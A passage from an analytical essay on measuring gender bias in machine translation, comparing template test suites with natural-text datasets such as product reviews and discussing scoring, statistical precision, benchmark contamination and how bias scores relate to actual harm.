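Most of these tests need a list of jobs stereotyped as male or female, and the list often comes from another country. WinoTR uses the labels from WinoMT, which are based on US job statistics. Xu and colleagues also used US figures because they found no comparable ones for China or Portuguese-speaking countries, though they checked the labels against broader job categories in Portugal and the EU. They label any job with fewer than 40% women as male-stereotyped, so dentists (38.8% women) get the same label as carpenters (4.2%).

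Gender stereotypes do not always carry over from one language to another. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) notes that English speakers strongly associate "doctor" with men, while in many Slavic and Baltic languages the association is weaker or even female, because more women there work in medicine. The choice of country can also affect the measured error rate. In the Hungarian study, Google Translate's error rate was 35% by Hungarian statistics and 44% by US ones, although part of that difference may arise because the US figures cover fewer job categories.

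It isn't obvious whether a test should use stereotypes from the source language's country or the target language's. Farkas and Németh argue that both are relevant, because a system may have learned from texts originally written in either language. A Turkish-to-German system could have learned to associate tailors with a particular gender from Turkish, German or even English texts.

In WinoTR, the systems never used the feminine for editors, tailors or writers in neutral sentences, although the list labels all three as female. Perhaps Turkish speakers see these as men's jobs, or perhaps the masculine default was too strong for the stereotype to matter. If the three jobs had male labels instead, and each of the 40 jobs had equal weight, the headline result for stereotype consistency without a cue would rise from 62.9% to about 70%, with no change to any translation.

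## Do results from templates carry over to ordinary text and current systems?

People use machine translation for emails, reviews and novels, and the systems change every few months. Results from a template suite matter to them only if the same behaviour appears in ordinary text and in newer systems.

### What templates offer

In a template suite, the researcher knows exactly what differs between two sentences and how many sentences of each kind there are, which is rarely possible with ordinary text. Only 15 of the 1,000 product reviews in *GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2025) make the writer's gender explicit, for example by mentioning a pregnancy, and 14 of those are by women and one is by a man. At that rate, finding 100 men who state their gender would take roughly 100,000 reviews. Dawkins and colleagues got 176 anti-stereotypical cases for their dialogue suite by filling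 slots in templates.

It is also easy to add a missing control to a template, such as a plain "nurse" beside the "pretty nurse". Moving a template to another language takes more work. *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023) adapted WinoMT to translation from Hindi into English. Hindi pronouns do not distinguish "he" from "she", so the researchers wrote 704 new sentences by hand, with gender cues in adjectives, verbs and postpositions (words that work like prepositions but follow the noun). Scoring was simple because a program only had to look for masculine or feminine pronouns in the English.

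### What templates leave out

Template sentences are artificial, and Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced artificial biases into WinoMT. They write that natural sentences from many source languages would ideally supplement the test suite.

Most template sets also cover few kinds of sentence. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), WinoMT tests only whether the translated occupation has the same gender as the pronoun, which limits the kinds of bias it can detect. In *Yeswa-Stories*, Mamo and Nigatu (2026) object that template benchmarks usually focus on occupations, and that benchmarks translated from English may mean little in other cultures. Their dataset has 1,300 sentences in Amharic, Afaan Oromo and Tigrinya, drawn from Wikipedia articles about notable African women and from local sources.

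Small changes in wording can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Xu and colleagues used two Chinese templates, one with "she" after the occupation and one with "she" before it. DeepL did far better on the second template than on the first, while Ministral 14B did far worse, so Ministral ranked far above DeepL on the first template and far below it on the second.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues found similar effects inside WinoMT. They marked features of its sentences unrelated to job stereotypes, such as whether the occupation is the subject of the sentence. They also made versions with a first name, as in "The mechanic Anne called to inform someone that she had completed the repair." Most of these features significantly affected how much a system's translations varied, and names had an effect even though the pronoun already showed the worker's gender. Two suites with the same list of jobs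 could therefore give different results because one usually makes the worker the subject.

A suite with many templates can report a result for each, which shows how much the results depend on wording. The adverb sentences in the dialogue suite all use one template, so their results may not hold even for other sentences about how someone speaks.

### Real sentences with controlled changes

*MT-GenEval* is designed to combine real text with the control of a template. The researchers took English sentences from Wikipedia that mention people of only one gender, and annotators rewrote each sentence for the other gender. In one example, a woman educated by dour nuns becomes a man educated by dour monks. Professional translators wrote reference translations of both versions in eight languages. The test set has 300 pairs of sentences, and a system gets credit for a pair only if both translations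 have the right gender.

A second part of *MT-GenEval* contains 1,100 sentences that mention one person by profession and leave the gender open. One or two preceding sentences settle it. This part covers stereotypes:

| Profession's stereotype | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 150 | 150 |
| Male | 150 | 150 |
| Neutral | 250 | 250 |

The first part has matched pairs and the second has stereotype labels, but neither has both. If a system does worse in the second part on the 150 women in stereotypically male professions than on the 150 men, the reason may be the stereotype, or it may be that the women and men appear in different sentences. The dialogue suite has both matched pairs and stereotype labels, but its dialogues sound odd.

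Varied sentences are harder to score too. *MT-GenEval* has two reference translations for each sentence, one with the right gender and one with the wrong gender. A program lists the words that occur only in the wrong one and marks a translation as incorrect if it contains any of them:

incorrect if (words in wrong reference − words in right reference) ∩ words in translation ≠ ∅

In one Spanish example, a car runs over a male librarian. The program detects a feminine translation by looking for the words "bibliotecaria" and "atropellada". It would therefore count "Luego, la encargada de la biblioteca fue arrollada por un auto" as correct, even though this translation also makes the librarian a woman. On the second part of the test set, the program's agreement with human judges, measured by F1, ranged from 0.80 for Hindi to 0.89 for Spanish. On the rewritten pairs, the human judges agreed so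 little with each other that the researchers could not check the program.

*MT-GenEval* is also less natural than ordinary Wikipedia text. Its rewritten pairs contain no first names and never mention people of different genders together, so they cannot show whether a system gives one person the gender of a pronoun that refers to another, as some systems did on WinoMT.

BUG contains more than 100,000 English sentences, taken unaltered from large bodies of text by searching for grammatical patterns that link an occupation to a gendered pronoun. These sentences vary far more than templates do, but they reflect the imbalances of their sources. If writers mention few female mechanics, the search will find few, and a stereotype test needs those cases most. The sentences about male and female mechanics will also differ in ways other than gender.

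mGeNTE, the multilingual extension of GeNTE, uses sentences from the European Parliament. Half of them leave gender open and half state it, so a good system should use neutral wording in the first half and gendered wording in the second. It is one of the few natural-text sets with both ambiguous and determined cases. Because these are different sentences, however, a difference between the two halves could partly reflect their content.

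### A thousand product reviews

Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski used unaltered Amazon reviews instead of templates. They chose 100 reviews from 2023 in each of ten product categories. Every review has at least ten uses of "I" and no more than 250 words. In Russian and Serbian, the writer's past-tense verbs and adjectives show gender, so a system has to choose a gender many times when translating a typical review.

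A program finds those words and counts the masculine (m) and feminine (f) ones. The review's label depends on this proportion:

gp = (m − f) / (m + f)

A review with a value above 0.4 counts as masculine, one below −0.4 as feminine, and one in between as mixed. The gender score is the percentage of reviews that are masculine minus the percentage that are feminine. The researchers treat scores from −10 to 10 as balanced.

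Of the 40 systems that translated into Russian, 33 leaned masculine and seven were balanced. For Serbian, 28 of 35 leaned masculine and seven were balanced. No system leaned feminine in either language. Here are the scores by category for two systems:

| Category | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Russian | ONLINE-G, Russian | ONLINE-G, Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby products | −77 | −43 | 63 |
| Beauty and personal care | −73 | −79 | 74 |
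| Pet supplies | −52 | −29 | 89 |
| Health and household | −31 | −53 | 88 |
| Home and kitchen | −22 | −49 | 82 |
| Sports and outdoors | 17 | 24 | 89 |
| Tools and home improvement | 33 | 39 | 91 |
| Automotive | 71 | 58 | 97 |
| Musical instruments | 74 | 76 | 98 |
| Video games | 77 | 79 | 96 |
| All reviews | 1.7 | 2.3 | 86.7 |

Gemini's balanced score comes from the choice of products. It would be 21 without baby and beauty products, and −29 without cars, musical instruments and video games. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski draw the same conclusion about all the balanced systems.

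ONLINE-G's Serbian scores vary much less, but this is probably the floor effect that also limited GPT-4's adverb results in Spanish.

The scores for single categories are imprecise. With 100 reviews, a score near zero has a standard error of about 10 points, so Gemini's 17 for sports could be chance. The differences between beauty products and video games, at more than 100 points, are too large to be chance.

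Long texts, unlike one-sentence templates, can also show whether a system keeps the writer's gender the same. ONLINE-G's Russian output had 189 mixed reviews and ONLINE-W's had 188, while Gemini's had three. ONLINE-G's results on the dialogue suite suggested that it translates one sentence at a time, which would explain the changes in gender. The true number of inconsistent reviews is higher, because a review with, for example, five feminine words and two masculine ones has a proportion of −0.43 and counts as feminine.

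More than 99% of the words the program marked described the writer. It found 95% of such words in Serbian but only 76% in Russian, mainly because the grammar software left out information about some common adjectives. In a manual check of 100 other reviews, the missed words had not caused wrong labels for whole reviews.

The product category still combines several cues. Reviews of musical instruments came out almost as masculine as reviews of video games, which surprised the researchers. A template such as "I was happy with the [product]" could separate the effect of the product from that of the other cues.

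### Is emotion a cue?

In *Can Emotions Signal Gender?*, Manakhimova and Lapshinova-Koltunski (2026) looked for one such cue in an older set of 196 Amazon reviews that professional translators, translation students and three language models had translated into Russian. They used a classifier to label the emotions in the English text, then checked whether certain emotions were associated with feminine translations. Of the emotions that psychologists have found people link to women, only love was common enough to test. The table leaves out reviews with mixed or no gender.

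| Translator | Feminine when the review expresses love | Feminine otherwise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 56% | 25% | 0.017 |
| Students | 56% | 18% | 0.002 |
| Llama | 47% | 15% | 0.005 |
| Mistral | 29% | 15% | 0.201 |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 14% | 0.313 |

The researchers report the pattern in both human groups and in Llama, but their conclusion that it is absent in GPT-4 and Mistral is too strong. All five groups lean the same way, and each percentage for love is based on only 16 to 21 reviews. The difference between Llama's effect and GPT-4's is 0.92 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of about 0.8, so it could easily be due to chance.

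The positive results are tentative too. The researchers ran 40 tests, covering eight emotions in each of five groups. Under Holm's method, the smallest p-value must be below 0.00125, and none is. If love is the only hypothesis, the results for the students and Llama pass. The emotion labels are also uncertain, since GPT-4o chose the same main emotion as the classifier for only 32% of the reviews. Product category probably does not explain the pattern, because 22 of the 27 "love" reviews were about products that do not usually attract feminine translations.

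A template could test the idea directly by changing "I loved this phone" to "I admired this phone". Researchers can find cues in ordinary text that they would not have thought to put in a template, and then use a template to isolate them.

Natural text also makes it easier to compare systems with people. Human translators also defaulted to the masculine. Among reviews with a clear gender, the professionals made 71% masculine and the students 77%, compared with 81% to 84% for the language models. Manakhimova and Lapshinova-Koltunski also cite an English–German comparison of DeepL with 22 people. Putting a word for a person's role in a full sentence, instead of presenting it alone, changed 44% of the human gender labels but only 17% of DeepL's.

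### Do the rankings agree?

Few studies have directly tested whether template results predict behaviour on ordinary text by running both kinds of text through the same systems, in the same language pair, and comparing the system rankings.

Murillo and colleagues come fairly close to comparing templates with ordinary text. They made a Basque version of WinoMT, built FLORES+Gender from an existing set of general translation texts, and ran both on several systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Every system showed a strong masculine preference on the WinoMT version. The effect on FLORES+Gender was weaker and less regular, with some models translating sentences about men slightly better. But the first test counts masculine forms in translations from Basque, while the second measures the quality of translations into Basque. Because Basque hardly marks gender, the second test gave systems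 few chances to make gender errors, so its weaker effect does not show that templates exaggerate bias.

In GENDER1PERSON, 34 systems translated the same reviews into both Russian and Serbian, which are related languages, and their scores in the two languages have a correlation of about 0.66. ONLINE-G was balanced in Russian but very masculine in Serbian, and ONLINE-B scored 46.9 in Russian and 3.7 in Serbian. If one suite ranks systems so differently in two Slavic languages, a ranking from Czech dialogue is a poor guide to how the same systems would translate Russian reviews.

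The general findings agree across datasets more than the rankings do. Masculine defaults are common in templates, in the human-written GEST sentences and in reviews. Sentences about beauty were the most feminine group in GEST, and beauty reviews were among the most feminine in GENDER1PERSON. Some findings differ. For example, Dawkins and colleagues found feminine defaults in a few Czech systems, but nothing similar appeared in the reviews. The evidence supports expecting stereotype effects in ordinary text, but not using templates to predict their size.

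### Which findings hold for systems from 2026?

A recent paper may describe old systems. Manna and colleagues published their comparison in 2026 but tested Llama 2 and its descendants, and the GPT-4 translations in the emotion study date from December 2024. A service's results can also change while its name stays the same, as Google Translate's Icelandic results did over 20 months.

In the Chinese–Portuguese tests from early 2026, which are among the most current, the best models almost always followed a stated "she" in short sentences about one person, but the masculine default remained in every system. These sentences are much easier than the dialogue suite's conversations, so the same models might not follow a "she" that contradicts a long stereotyped description.

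Stereotypes in newer language models may also differ by language. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared how six models associate personality traits with gender in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese, using survey data from 48 countries as the human standard. A model could look close to that standard on average while linking different traits to each gender in different languages. The study did not test translation, but its result is another reason not to rely on a balanced total.

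The published scores for the dialogue suite only cover systems up to 2024, so it is unknown whether the newest models still translate a narrator as female because of the word "gently". Yusuf Öztop's suite at the 2026 conference doesn't test this either, because it covers occupations in translation from Turkish.

### When the system is more than a model

A translation system may now have several steps. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks a language model to refine its translation repeatedly, producing a pool of candidates. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most wins becomes the final translation.

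The judges that choose the final translation could affect its gender more than the translator does. Suppose a model produces five independent candidates, each with a 60% chance of being masculine, and the candidates are otherwise equally good. If gender doesn't affect the judges' choice, 60% of the final translations will be masculine. If the judges always rate masculine candidates higher, even slightly, the share rises to 99%, because the result is feminine only when all five candidates are feminine. Real candidates are not independent, so the increase would probably be smaller.

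Filandrianos and colleagues found that automatic quality metrics prefer masculine or feminine translations depending on the occupation. Developers are now replacing those metrics. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to judge translations because older metrics no longer match human ratings well. A test like GAMBIT+ would show whether the new judges also prefer translations in which engineers are male.

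The prompt can also affect results, since requests for neutral or alternative forms have changed the output of some models. For the 2026 round, WMT let test suite providers write a prompt for every source text. A provider could therefore treat the prompt as another slot in the template and send the same sentence twice, once with a plain request and once with a note that the speaker's gender is unknown. The plain version is needed because a good result with the note might show only that the model follows instructions, and most users do not give instructions about gender.

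Whether results carry over also depends on how much text a system processes at once. The 2026 WMT test set consists of whole documents, which should favour systems that use context. These systems can find a "she" several sentences away but can also pick up a stereotype from the same distance, and single-sentence templates don't test for either.

### Published tests and machine-written ones

WMT makes all submitted source sentences public, and WinoMT has been available since 2019, so later models may have trained on these sentences. Stanovsky and colleagues warned from the start that WinoMT would probably be easy to overfit, meaning a system could learn to do well on the test without getting better at the task.

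Similarly, Saunders and colleagues' extra training raised WinoMT accuracy but also made systems give the pronoun's gender to the wrong person more often. Their training sentences did not come from WinoMT, and training on the test sentences themselves could produce an even more misleading improvement.

Seeing the test sentences in training matters differently for ambiguous cases, because they have no right answer to memorise. A developer could still train a system to split its translations of the published sentences evenly between masculine and feminine, but the system might not do the same with other text.

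Templates make it fairly easy to check whether a system has learned the published test sentences. A researcher can fill the slots with new words of the same kind, write a few new frames, and compare accuracy on the new and published sentences. Clearly lower accuracy on the new sentences would suggest that the system had learned the old ones. There is little direct evidence on how much exposure to the published sentences has affected results on gender suites.

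WMT's 2026 rules also allow providers to use language models to write and score test suites, as long as they describe this and it does not bias the results. A model that writes "stereotypical characters" will draw on the stereotypes it has learned, so a translation system built on the same model may be more affected by them than other systems. Using several models to write the characters would reduce this problem.

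Scoring is also difficult. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski tried using language models to label the reviews. The models found more of the words that describe the writer, but they also marked many words about other people and objects. Researchers who use a model this way need to check it against a sample of human labels from each condition.

### Does a larger score mean more harm?

A bias score is based on counts of words in translations, but the harm depends on how those words affect people. A masculine default makes women less visible. A stereotype effect associates people with conventional gender roles. A system that uses masculine forms for someone the source calls "she" misgenders a particular woman. A score that combines these effects has no clear meaning unless the researcher explains which harm it represents and who suffers it.

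The review data show how much a system's score can differ from its consequences. The table estimates how many writers would find the wrong gender in the Russian translation of their review, assuming that 500 women and 500 men wrote the reviews and that the system's choice of gender was unrelated to the writer's gender. Mixed reviews count as wrong for everyone.

| System | Gender score | Women affected | Men affected | Total |
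|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 | 251 | 243 | 494 |
| TranssionMT | 98.5 | 497 | 5 | 502 |
| ONLINE-G | 2.3 | 301 | 289 | 590 |

TranssionMT has almost the highest possible score and Gemini one of the lowest, yet they get the gender of about the same number of writers wrong. The score measures how unequally errors fall on women and men, not how many there are. ONLINE-G makes the most errors, but they are split almost evenly between women and men. In reality, women may write most beauty reviews and men most car reviews. Gemini's stereotypes would then reduce its total errors, and the remaining ones would fall mainly on women who review cars and men who review cosmetics.

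The effort needed to correct an error also varies. One short Serbian review in the GENDER1PERSON paper has five feminine words and two masculine ones. A woman would have to change two words and a man five, but the suite just counts the review as feminine. When people correct the gender in machine translations, they spend more time and effort on references to women than on references to men, and automatic bias scores have not reflected the size of that difference. If a shop translates a woman's review automatically, she may never learn that the Russian version uses masculine forms for her, so she can't correct them.

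A cue's effect on ordinary text also depends on how often it occurs, which a template suite cannot measure because its designer sets the frequency. CUNI-MH's adverb effect in Czech was 57 points. If one in 1,000 ambiguous sentences had such an adverb, switching from masculine to feminine adverbs would change the gender in about 57 of 100,000 sentences. A masculine default 5 points stronger would affect 5,000 of them.

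Few studies measure consequences directly. Mohammed and colleagues did so by asking readers to count the people in translated stories, because a wrong count means that the translation misled the reader. The dialogue suite's scores can show that an adverb changed a narrator's gender, but not whether readers noticed, whether the change affected their view of the character, or how long a translator would need to correct it.
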